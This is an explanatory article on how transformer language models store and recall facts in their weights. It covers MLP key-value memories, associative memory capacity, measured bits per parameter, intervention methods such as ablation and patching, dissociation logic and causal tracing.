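# Where transformer language models store factual and task knowledge, and how interventions on their weights reveal it

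## Weight matrices, facts, tasks and the kinds of intervention

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word and the model cannot look it up elsewhere, so the answer must come from the weights, the numbers that training adjusted and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights when the prompt does not contain it.

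Researchers try to find which weights hold a given piece of knowledge, mostly by changing part of the model and measuring what it can still do. Localization is the claim that a fact or ability depends on a small, identified part of the model. Testing such a claim requires some understanding of how the weights turn a prompt into an answer.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, here "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is". Its embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vectors for these five tokens and adds information about their positions. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that researchers still often study, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector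 has 768 entries.

Each position's vector then passes through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $i$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of an attention layer and $m$ the output of an MLP layer.

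Attention moves information between positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) defines its output as a weighted sum of value vectors, with weights that depend on query and key vectors. Separate weight matrices produce the three kinds of vector from the residual stream. The query matrix produces a query at "is", which the model compares with the keys at "is" and every earlier position. If the key at "France" matches well, the value vector from "France" gets a large weight in the sum that attention adds at "is". Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel.

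After the last layer, the model takes only the final token's residual stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). This gives each vocabulary token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Stored knowledge about France can therefore affect the prediction only if it reaches the vector at "is", the final token.

The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer) works on each position separately:

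$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream vector at one position, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry, and the two $b$ terms are constant vectors called biases. In the original transformer, $f$ was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the layer widened a vector of 512 entries to 2,048 before shrinking it back.

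Each entry of that wide middle vector belongs to one neuron. Neuron $i$ has a row of input weights $k_i$ in $W_{\text{in}}$ and a column of output weights $v_i$ in $W_{\text{out}}$. A matrix times a vector is the sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector, so the formula becomes a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_i(x) = f(k_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

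The neuron's activation, $a_i(x)$, changes with the input, but its output vector $v_i$ is the same for every input. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) therefore treats the input weights as keys and the output vectors as stored values. GPT-2's 12 layers have 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) worked out how one term of the sum affects the prediction. If the prediction were computed directly from the residual stream at this point, adding $a_i v_i$ would multiply the score of token $w$, before the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, by $\exp(a_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$, where $e_w$ is the token's embedding. In a made-up example, an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 with "Paris" would raise the odds of "Paris" by a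 factor of about 2.7 against a token with a dot product of zero. Later layers can still amplify or cancel the effect. The formulas also leave out a normalization step that rescales vectors as they pass through the model, but Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold with it.

Meng and colleagues apply the idea of a memory in a second way, treating the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$ as one associative memory, a matrix that returns a stored value vector when given its key vector. The key is then the full list of activations in the layer, and no single neuron needs to stand for anything. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) calls these two approaches the per-neuron and per-layer views. The per-neuron view leads researchers to look for neurons to delete, while the per-layer view leads them to look for a change to the matrix as a whole.

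Many newer models, including Llama 3.2, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors that produce two numbers. One number passes through the nonlinearity and is then multiplied by the other to give the neuron's activation. The MLP's output is still the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector. But each neuron now consists of three slices of weights instead of two, and anyone who wants to delete or copy a whole neuron has to account for all three.

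### Facts, tasks and the source of an answer

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital-of, Paris). Meng and colleagues test for a fact by prompting the model with the subject and relation and checking whether it predicts the object. Many prompts can test the same triple. A researcher can leave the sentence open, offer four cities to choose from, or ask whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true.

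A task is a way of using knowledge that can be scored, usually by accuracy. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure accuracy as the share of held-out prompts on which the model's most probable token is the correct answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, build each of their 46 tasks from minimal pairs, which are pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Two tasks about the same fact may not use the same weights.

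The most important distinction between tasks is whether the prompt contains the answer. In closed-book question answering, a term from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), the model gets only the question. If the prompt also includes a passage with the answer, the model can take the answer from the passage, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the weights hold the fact.

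*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured the gap on nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public, and sorted questions by whether that text contained the answer. When it contained the answer to a question from the SQuAD reading test, a model with 1.9 billion parameters matched the answer exactly 11.4% of the time closed-book and 67.2% of the time with the original passage in the prompt. When the training text lacked the answer, the closed-book figure was 1.5%. Even with the answer in the prompt, the models did better on questions whose answers they had seen in training.

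Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, separated factual recall from reading skill during training. They replaced names of people, places and other entities in the training text with placeholders, then compared the resulting models with ordinary ones of the same design. Closed-book accuracy fell to near chance. With the relevant text in the prompt, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 48.5% on LAMA, a test of factual statements, against 43.2% for the ordinary model. The drop in recall is weaker evidence than the reading scores, because the procedure also hides names at test time, and no model can recall the capital of a country whose name it never receives. The reading scores show that a model can learn to extract answers from text while storing very little about the entities in it.

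### The kinds of intervention

Researchers change models in six main ways.

| Intervention | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing (a form of ablation) | Sets a component's output or its weights to zero | One run if applied to the output, permanently if applied to the weights |
| Patching | Copies an internal activation from one run into another | That run only |
| Masking | Switches many components or weights on or off, following a learned choice | As long as the mask is in place |
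| Editing | Adds a calculated matrix to a weight matrix to change one behaviour | Permanently |
| Removing directions | Subtracts rank-one components, matrices formed from two vectors, from a weight matrix | Permanently |
| Transplanting | Copies weights, or trained changes to them, from one model into another | Permanently, in the receiving model |

The table lists zeroing as both a temporary and a permanent change, and for neurons the two can be equivalent. If a researcher forces $a_i(x)$ to zero at every position of every input, the layer's output is the sum over all the other neurons plus $b_{\text{out}}$. Leaving the activation alone and setting $v_i$ to zero in the weight matrix gives the same output for every input, so an experiment that silences a neuron everywhere is also an experiment on weights.

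Deleting the input weights $k_i$ has the same effect only if the bias $b_i$ is deleted too. Otherwise the neuron keeps adding the constant vector $f(b_i)\,v_i$. A weight edit can also reproduce mean ablation, which fixes the activation at its average value $\bar a_i$ instead of at zero. The edit deletes $v_i$ and adds $\bar a_i v_i$ to the output bias.

Patching, by contrast, changes activations during a single run. Suppose a researcher runs "The capital of Italy is", records an MLP layer's activations at "Italy", and inserts them at "France" during a run of the original prompt. The model may now answer "Rome", but $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are unchanged, so the next run of the prompt will give "Paris" again. No single change to the weights would reproduce the patch in general, because the inserted activations depend on which second prompt the researcher chose.

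A successful patch therefore shows where a signal passes, but not which weights produced it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that a module can look important because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even when its own parameters hold little of the ability. To address this, they keep the input fixed and transplant weights from a specialized model into its base model.

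### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and dissociation

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if it alone restores the behaviour, and specific if removing it leaves other behaviours unaffected.

Necessity needs a control, since removing any large set of neurons is likely to do some damage. Li and Subramani compare the set $S$ with a random set $R$ of the same size and the same mix of component types:

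$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{without } R) - \text{acc}(\text{without } S)}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

In an invented example, a model might score 80% on closed-book recall when intact, 76% without the random neurons and 30% without the chosen ones. The result would be (76 − 30)/80, or about 0.58.

Papers use "sufficient" in a stronger and a weaker sense, and only the stronger one matches the definition above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it in the stronger sense, as the behaviour occurring when only that component is active. However, the test it gives is a patch, which cannot establish this because it leaves the rest of the model running. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) explicitly uses the weaker sense, in which a component is sufficient if swapping its activations between a singular and a plural sentence shifts the predicted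 verb accordingly.

Sufficiency does not imply necessity either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other routes through the model may be able to produce the same output, in which case removing the patched route would have little effect. The whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes, so a useful claim must also concern a small part of it.

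Testing whether an intervention is specific requires a second task. If the intervention harms task A but spares task B, the result is a single dissociation, a concept from neuropsychology. If a second intervention harms B but spares A, the two results together are a double dissociation. In the invented example below, the intact model scores 80% on both tasks.

| Invented accuracies | Closed-book recall | Reading the answer in the prompt |
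|---|---|---|
| Without neuron set 1 | 30% | 79% |
| Without neuron set 2 | 78% | 35% |

The top row alone is a single dissociation, which could arise simply because recall is the more fragile task, so that any damage of a certain size hurts it first. The bottom row rules that out. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the proof in general form. The proof assumes that both scores depend on a single quantity, such as the model's overall health, and that neither score ever falls when the quantity rises. From the top row to the bottom, recall improves, which requires the quantity to rise, but reading gets worse, which requires it to fall. At least two quantities must therefore be involved.

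Published measures of specificity compare different cells of such a table. A dissociation compares scores along a row, with one intervention and two tasks. Li and Subramani compare scores down a column, with one task and several interventions. They measure how much removing a task's own components harms it, then subtract the average harm to that task from removing other tasks' components. Across five models and six tasks, one of their two methods for picking components gave a difference of 0.7 percentage points when the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 29.4 points when they were single neurons. Most of the sets of heads and layers were necessary for their own task, but about equally necessary for the others.

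Han and colleagues compared both ways. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they picked the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative version of each problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. This was a patching experiment, but zero and mean ablation gave similar results, so by the argument above the finding carries over to weights.

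Real patients' scores are seldom as clear-cut as the invented ones. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 people with damage to the same nerve tract in the left hemisphere. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% and repeated every word. Across the whole group, however, the two scores were positively correlated (0.73). Neuropsychologists have usually taken a double dissociation as a sign that two brain areas are relatively independent. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* traces this reading to a disputed assumption that the mind consists of modules, and *Systemic neuropsychology* adds that double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks without separate modules.

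## Why training stores facts in the weights

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training text. Suppose the text contains "The capital of France is Paris". A model that has learned only that some capital should follow "is", and spreads its probability evenly over 200 capitals, has a loss of about 5.3 at that point. If it puts 90% on "Paris", the loss is about 0.1.

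Only the weights can store the link between France and Paris from one piece of training text to the next. A weight change that makes the model predict "Paris" from "capital" and "France" lowers the loss every time the fact comes up. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it tends to produce such changes.

### How a gradient step writes an association

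A single matrix $W$ can store links of this kind. Each fact $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which stands for the question, and a value vector $v_i$, which stands for the answer. (Here $i$ counts facts, whereas in the MLP formula it counted neurons.) To recall a fact, the model multiplies $W$ by the key and picks the candidate answer whose value vector has the largest dot product with the result.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show that one step of gradient descent can build such a memory. They use a correlation loss, which falls as the right answers' scores rise:

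$$L(W) = -\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$$

The derivative of $v_i^\top W k_i$ with respect to $W$ is the matrix $v_i k_i^\top$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step of size one from $W = 0$ gives

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

Each term is a rank-one component that reads the direction $k_i$ and writes the direction $v_i$. Researchers call the sum a Hebbian memory.

Language models train on the ordinary loss rather than the correlation loss, which has no minimum and keeps falling as $W$ grows. The first step is almost the same for both losses. At $W = 0$ the model gives every candidate answer the same probability, so the step on the ordinary loss is proportional to $\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)\, k_i^\top$, where $\bar v$ is the average of the candidates' value vectors. Later steps put more weight on the facts that the model still gets wrong.

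Multiplying the memory by one of its keys gives

$$W k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term is the correct value. The rest is interference from other facts, which disappears if all the keys are at right angles to one another. But a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ such keys.

A memory can hold more than that if it tolerates some interference. Take three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

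$$k_1 = (1, 0), \quad k_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad k_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Let them serve as both keys and values, and map each to the next, so that 1 leads to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 back to 1. The memory is

$$W = k_2 k_1^\top + k_3 k_2^\top + k_1 k_3^\top = 1.5 \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

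which is 1.5 times a rotation by 120 degrees. Multiplying it by $k_1$ gives $1.5\,k_2$. The right answer, $k_2$, scores 1.5 and the other two score −0.75 each, and the same holds for the other keys by symmetry. A two-by-two matrix therefore holds three associations, even though the plane has only two directions at right angles. The interference even helps here, as it supplies 0.5 of the right answer's 1.5.

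Adding associations together in one matrix can erase them. Suppose three keys sum to zero and all three should lead to the same value $k_1$. The sum of the outer products of value and key is then $k_1 (k_1 + k_2 + k_3)^\top = 0$, so the matrix stores nothing. For this reason, Nichani and colleagues' result for single matrices assumes that no two keys share an answer. Real facts often break this assumption, as when many people were born in Paris.

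### How many associations fit

Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt d$, positive or negative. If the matrix stores $N$ facts, a wrong answer's score is mostly a sum of $N$ terms of size about $1/d$ with random signs, or roughly $\sqrt N / d$ in total. The right answer scores about 1, so interference should be harmless as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix.

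Nichani and colleagues prove a version of this in which the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of weights, apart from powers of $\log N$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition for the simple sum as $d^2$ being much greater than $N (\log N)^4$, where $(\log N)^4$ is already about 2,300 for a thousand facts. Meeting this condition guarantees recall, but the condition doesn't set the maximum number of facts. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit of $N \log N = d^2/2$, using a version of the problem that decouples the constraints from different facts. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, the size of GPT-2's vectors, that limit would be about 29,000 associations, compared with 768 for keys at right angles. If every key has its own answer, the limit is about 0.7 bits per weight.

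An MLP can hold more facts without a wider residual stream. Nichani and colleagues show that an MLP with $m$ neurons can store a number of facts proportional to $m \times d$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Their construction gives the neurons random input weights and sets the output weights from the facts. Together, these weights raise the similarity between two keys to a power. A similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.001 when cubed, so the interference shrinks much faster than the signal. They also trained both kinds of memory in the ordinary way and measured the most facts each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The number of weights required grew in proportion to $N \log N$ for both.

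Nichani and colleagues studied whether the MLP or attention stores the facts, using a one-layer transformer that reads a subject token and a relation token scattered among noise tokens and has to produce the answer. They describe two sets of weights that solve the task perfectly. In one, attention finds the subject and the relation and adds their vectors, and the MLP maps that sum to the answer.

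The other model has no MLP. Attention's value and output matrices map "France" to the sum of all the facts stored about France, such as its capital and its president. They map "capital" to the sum of all capitals. "Paris" is the only answer in both sums, so it gets the highest score. Either part of the model can therefore hold the facts, provided that its number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of facts. In the paper's experiments with 32 subjects and 32 relations, trained models kept an accuracy near 100% as MLP parameters replaced attention parameters or the reverse, as long as they had enough attention to pick the two relevant tokens out of the noise.

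The same team worked out the order in which a simplified version of this model learns. When each relation has many subjects, each relation token appears far more often than each subject token, so the weights that read relations grow first. For a while the model's output depends on "capital" but not on "France", and it gives each capital its overall probability across all countries. In a run with eight possible answers per relation, the loss stayed near $\log 8$, or about 2.1, for some time before falling to zero. Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage, because the model's answers are plausible but usually wrong. Their proof covers linear attention with orthogonal keys, but they saw the same plateau with ordinary attention and random vectors. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) extends the analysis to a limited number of training examples,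 and *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) examines how the choice of optimizer changes the order of learning.

In that simplified model, the weights that link "capital" to capitals are separate from those that link "France" to Paris. Deleting the weights for "France" would leave a model that still answers with a capital, so a test that scored only the type of answer would show no damage.

### Measured capacity in bits

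The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many answers are possible. Picking one of 200 cities takes $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits. To recall $N$ independent facts, each with $M$ equally likely answers, a memory needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits, however it stores them.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure the capacity of models trained from scratch on invented biographies. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, and the employer determined the work city. The birth date contains 16 bits of information and the whole profile about 47, plus a few for the name. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

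Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly four million of these people. With only 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

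They found that models without any MLP layers also came close to storing 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, which is their most useful result for localization. This agrees with the one-layer models, where attention and MLP parameters could be traded for each other. MLP layers may still store most of the facts in a model that has them, but storage doesn't require them.

A model's capacity for storing facts also depends on the rest of its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven of every eight tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. The models learned which text was worth storing without being told in advance.

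*How much can language models memorize?* by Morris and colleagues reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, but the two studies counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the content of the facts, though the model presumably also used some of its weights to handle the varied sentences around them. Morris and colleagues removed anything a model could generalize from, then counted all the information the model held about its training data, which could include bits that didn't help it answer any question.

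*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for factual storage. The lower figure is the better guide because only the study that produced it measured facts. Even for random data, the amount stored per parameter varies with the set-up. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorized random labels stored about 0.78 bits per parameter, though this was not an upper limit.

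### Writing the weights by hand

The number of parameters a trained model needs to store facts is proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which is the best possible rate. To explain how models achieve this, several teams have tried to calculate fact-storing weights directly, without training.

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proof by Nichani and colleagues guarantees storage only with more parameters than the minimum, by a factor of the eleventh power of a logarithm. Taken literally, that factor would be over a billion for a thousand facts, although the construction needs far fewer parameters than this in practice.

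Dugan and colleagues narrow the gap with an MLP built in two parts. The first part maps each key to a short code for its answer, and the second, a final matrix, expands the code into a full-length vector. The code's length can be proportional to the logarithm of the number of answers, because the output only has to be closer to the right answer than to any other. In their tests, this construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' construction. MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer parameters than Dugan and colleagues' construction.

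They also found that an MLP needs more parameters to store facts when the answers' vectors are less well separated. They measured this separation by "decodability", the largest margin by which an output can score an answer above the closest alternative, after adjusting for the lengths of the vectors. Decodability explained over 97% of the variation in size for both the hand-built and the trained MLPs.

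Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, connect MLPs back to the sum of values times keys. Write an MLP without biases as $B\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of neuron activations and $B$ is the output matrix. For any $F$ example inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$, let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$. Then the average of $y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top$ equals $B\Sigma$, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse,

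$$B\phi(z) = \frac1F \sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i \; \phi(x_i)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \phi(z)$$

for every input $z$. The MLP is thus exactly a Hebbian memory of its own examples, with a corrected measure of similarity between keys. But the identity also holds for an MLP with random weights that has never learned a fact, so it cannot by itself show that a layer is a store of facts.

The evidence for storage is that constructed MLPs can hold $F$ facts with a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$. The best variant needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, but 6 to 10 times more than a trained MLP.

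Garcia and colleagues also found that a transformer can store a fact without being able to use it. Attention mixes some of the surrounding tokens into the key it passes to the MLP, so the key is slightly wrong. An MLP that scores the right answers only slightly above the wrong ones recalls every fact from exact keys but fails inside a transformer. Damage to attention could therefore stop recall while every fact remained in the MLP, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that attention had stored the facts.

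*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a less efficient design, with three separate neurons for each possible pair of subject and answer. One neuron returns the answer from the subject and relation, another returns the relation from the subject and answer, and the third returns the subject from the relation and answer. With 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers, this takes three million neurons.

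They then froze the MLP and trained only the attention weights on a new task. The model saw examples such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England" and had to infer the relation and apply it to another person. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. The model learned to use its facts in a new way without any change to the MLP weights that stored them.

### Facts in the embeddings

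All these constructions treat the vectors for subjects and answers as fixed and store the facts in the matrices that connect them. In a real model, training also adjusts the embeddings. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that the embeddings can then hold the facts.

The setup has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects with answers at random. In the construction, the embedding of "France" is a stack of $R$ blocks, each containing a code for the answer to one relation, such as France's capital or currency. The MLP uses the relation token to let one block through and shut off the others, and it needs no information about any particular country.

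The required embedding dimension is $6R \log N + 1$, so squaring the number of subjects, $N$, only about doubles it. The MLP's width also grows in proportion to $R \log N$. However, this construction moves the facts from the MLP into the embedding table, which has $N$ rows of length $6R \log N + 1$, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of the other constructions.

To see whether training finds this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, models with trainable embeddings reached perfect accuracy at 128 dimensions, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. In the trainable models, a linear map could recover each of a subject's answers from its embedding. The same method did no better than chance on frozen embeddings, because random vectors contain no facts.

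In their most direct test, they froze a trained model, drew a new set of random facts, and replaced the model's subject embeddings with new ones that encoded these facts in the format the model had learned. Without retraining, the model recalled the new facts with what they describe as substantial accuracy. An MLP that had memorized the old pairs should have failed. When they repeated the test on models trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was near chance.

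Models too small to store all their facts also made different mistakes depending on whether their embeddings were trainable or frozen. With 48-dimensional trainable embeddings, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers to another question about the same subject, such as naming a country's currency instead of its capital. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% of the errors were of this kind. Random guessing would give 0.37%.

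The evidence from pretrained models is preliminary. Ravfogel and colleagues examined five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, by training linear maps to predict the answer's output vector from the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. In the best layer, the map's first choice was right for 53% to 55% of the facts in a Wikipedia benchmark that the model knew. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

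These figures show that a subject's vector contains its attributes in a readable form, but not that the model reads them from there. They also don't show that the facts are stored in the embedding table. The input embeddings already contained some of the information, but the maps worked best roughly 50% to 80% of the way through the network. Earlier layers must have added the rest, and they may well have done so by using their MLPs as key-value memories. A pretrained model could therefore combine the two mechanisms, with some layers writing a subject's attributes into the residual stream and later ones selecting among them.

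### What an intervention should find under each account

Deleting the MLP would destroy recall whether the MLP stores the facts or only selects among facts in the embeddings. Deletion alone therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, but other interventions should give different results under each.

| Intervention | If the MLP stores the facts | If the MLP selects among facts in the subject's vector |
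|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole MLP | Recall fails | Recall fails |
| Give subjects new vectors that encode new facts, and keep the MLP | The model cannot recall the new facts | The model recalls the new facts |
| Delete the neurons that matter most for one fact | Losses depend on how the facts share neurons | The same relation fails for many subjects |
| Change one subject's vector | The MLP receives the wrong key, and recall of that subject's facts suffers | The subject's facts change to whatever the new vector encodes |

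Ravfogel and colleagues ran the test in the second row, and only in small models. They also made targeted changes to a subject's vector, which switched the answer for one relation and left the others mostly unchanged. The prediction about deleting neurons follows from their hand-built selector, and a trained selector may be less orderly.

If the MLP does store the facts, the effect of deleting a neuron depends on how it stores them. In the random-feature construction by Nichani and colleagues, every neuron contributes to every fact, so deleting a few should weaken all the facts slightly and lose the most fragile ones first. In the design by Huang and colleagues, deleting a single neuron can stop the model from naming Paris as the capital of France while it can still name France as the country whose capital is Paris. Deleting another neuron does the reverse, so the two deletions together would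 show a double dissociation between two tasks that use the same fact.

Selective damage is also possible when facts share all their weights. In the memory with three keys in the plane, setting the first column of the matrix to zero erases key 1's association, because the key now returns the zero vector. Keys 2 and 3 still lead to the right answers, but they also used the deleted column. Their right answers now score 1.125 against 0 for the closest rival, half the previous lead of 2.25. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss this drop and might conclude that the deleted weights did not help store the two surviving facts.

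## How a stored fact is recalled in a forward pass

A one-layer model has to look up a fact and output it in a single step. A pretrained model has dozens of layers and can spread recall over many of them during a forward pass (one run of a prompt through all the layers). To find out which parts of the model are involved, researchers have examined what individual neurons respond to, and have restored or blocked activations while the model answers a factual prompt.

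### What single neurons respond to

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* tested whether a neuron's input weights work as a key that matches patterns in text. The model, trained on Wikipedia articles, had 16 layers with 4,096 neurons each. The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer and computed their activations at every point in every training sentence. For each neuron, they kept the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of these openings.

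Annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 per neuron on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as sentence openings that end in the word "substitutes". In higher layers, more patterns concerned meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Only one person annotated each neuron, and the 25 examples that activated it most strongly reveal little about what weaker activations do.

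To test the output weights, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output vector by the output embeddings to rank every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top token was the one that followed the training example that activated the neuron most strongly. The tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Lower layers may produce vectors in a format that the output embeddings cannot decode.

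A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any of its neurons. Most predictions therefore depend on hundreds of neurons, and a typical neuron responds to several patterns. Deleting one neuron should therefore seldom remove exactly one fact.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt:

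1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so the model loses much of its information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
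3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but force one state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the right answer that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

They ran this on 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the output of MLP layers at that token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

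States at the last token of the prompt also had large effects in the final layers, where attention mattered more. Large effects at that token are unsurprising, since the model computes its prediction from the state there. The new finding was the peak in the middle layers, at an earlier word in the prompt.

The team also restored states while keeping the MLP outputs for the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, but restoring one in the higher layers worked almost as well as before. The answer must therefore depend on how the MLP layers in between change the subject's vector. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector for the subject and add its memorized properties, which attention later copies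 to the last token.

### States and weights

Causal tracing finds states that carry a fact, and the weights that store it may be elsewhere. By the formula for the residual stream, the state at layer 15 is a sum:

$$h^{(15)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{15} \left( a^{(l)} + m^{(l)} \right)$$

Restoring the hidden state at layer 15 brings back the clean embedding and the outputs of the first 15 layers all at once. A peak at layer 15 means that enough information about the subject has collected by then and that later layers can still use it. Any of the first 15 layers could have supplied that information.

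Restoring only MLP outputs narrows the search, but Sun and colleagues' objection to patching still applies, since a layer may just be amplifying a fact that was already in its input. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings doesn't help distinguish storing a fact from amplifying it, because the noise destroys a fact stored in the embeddings as well as the key to a fact stored in an MLP.

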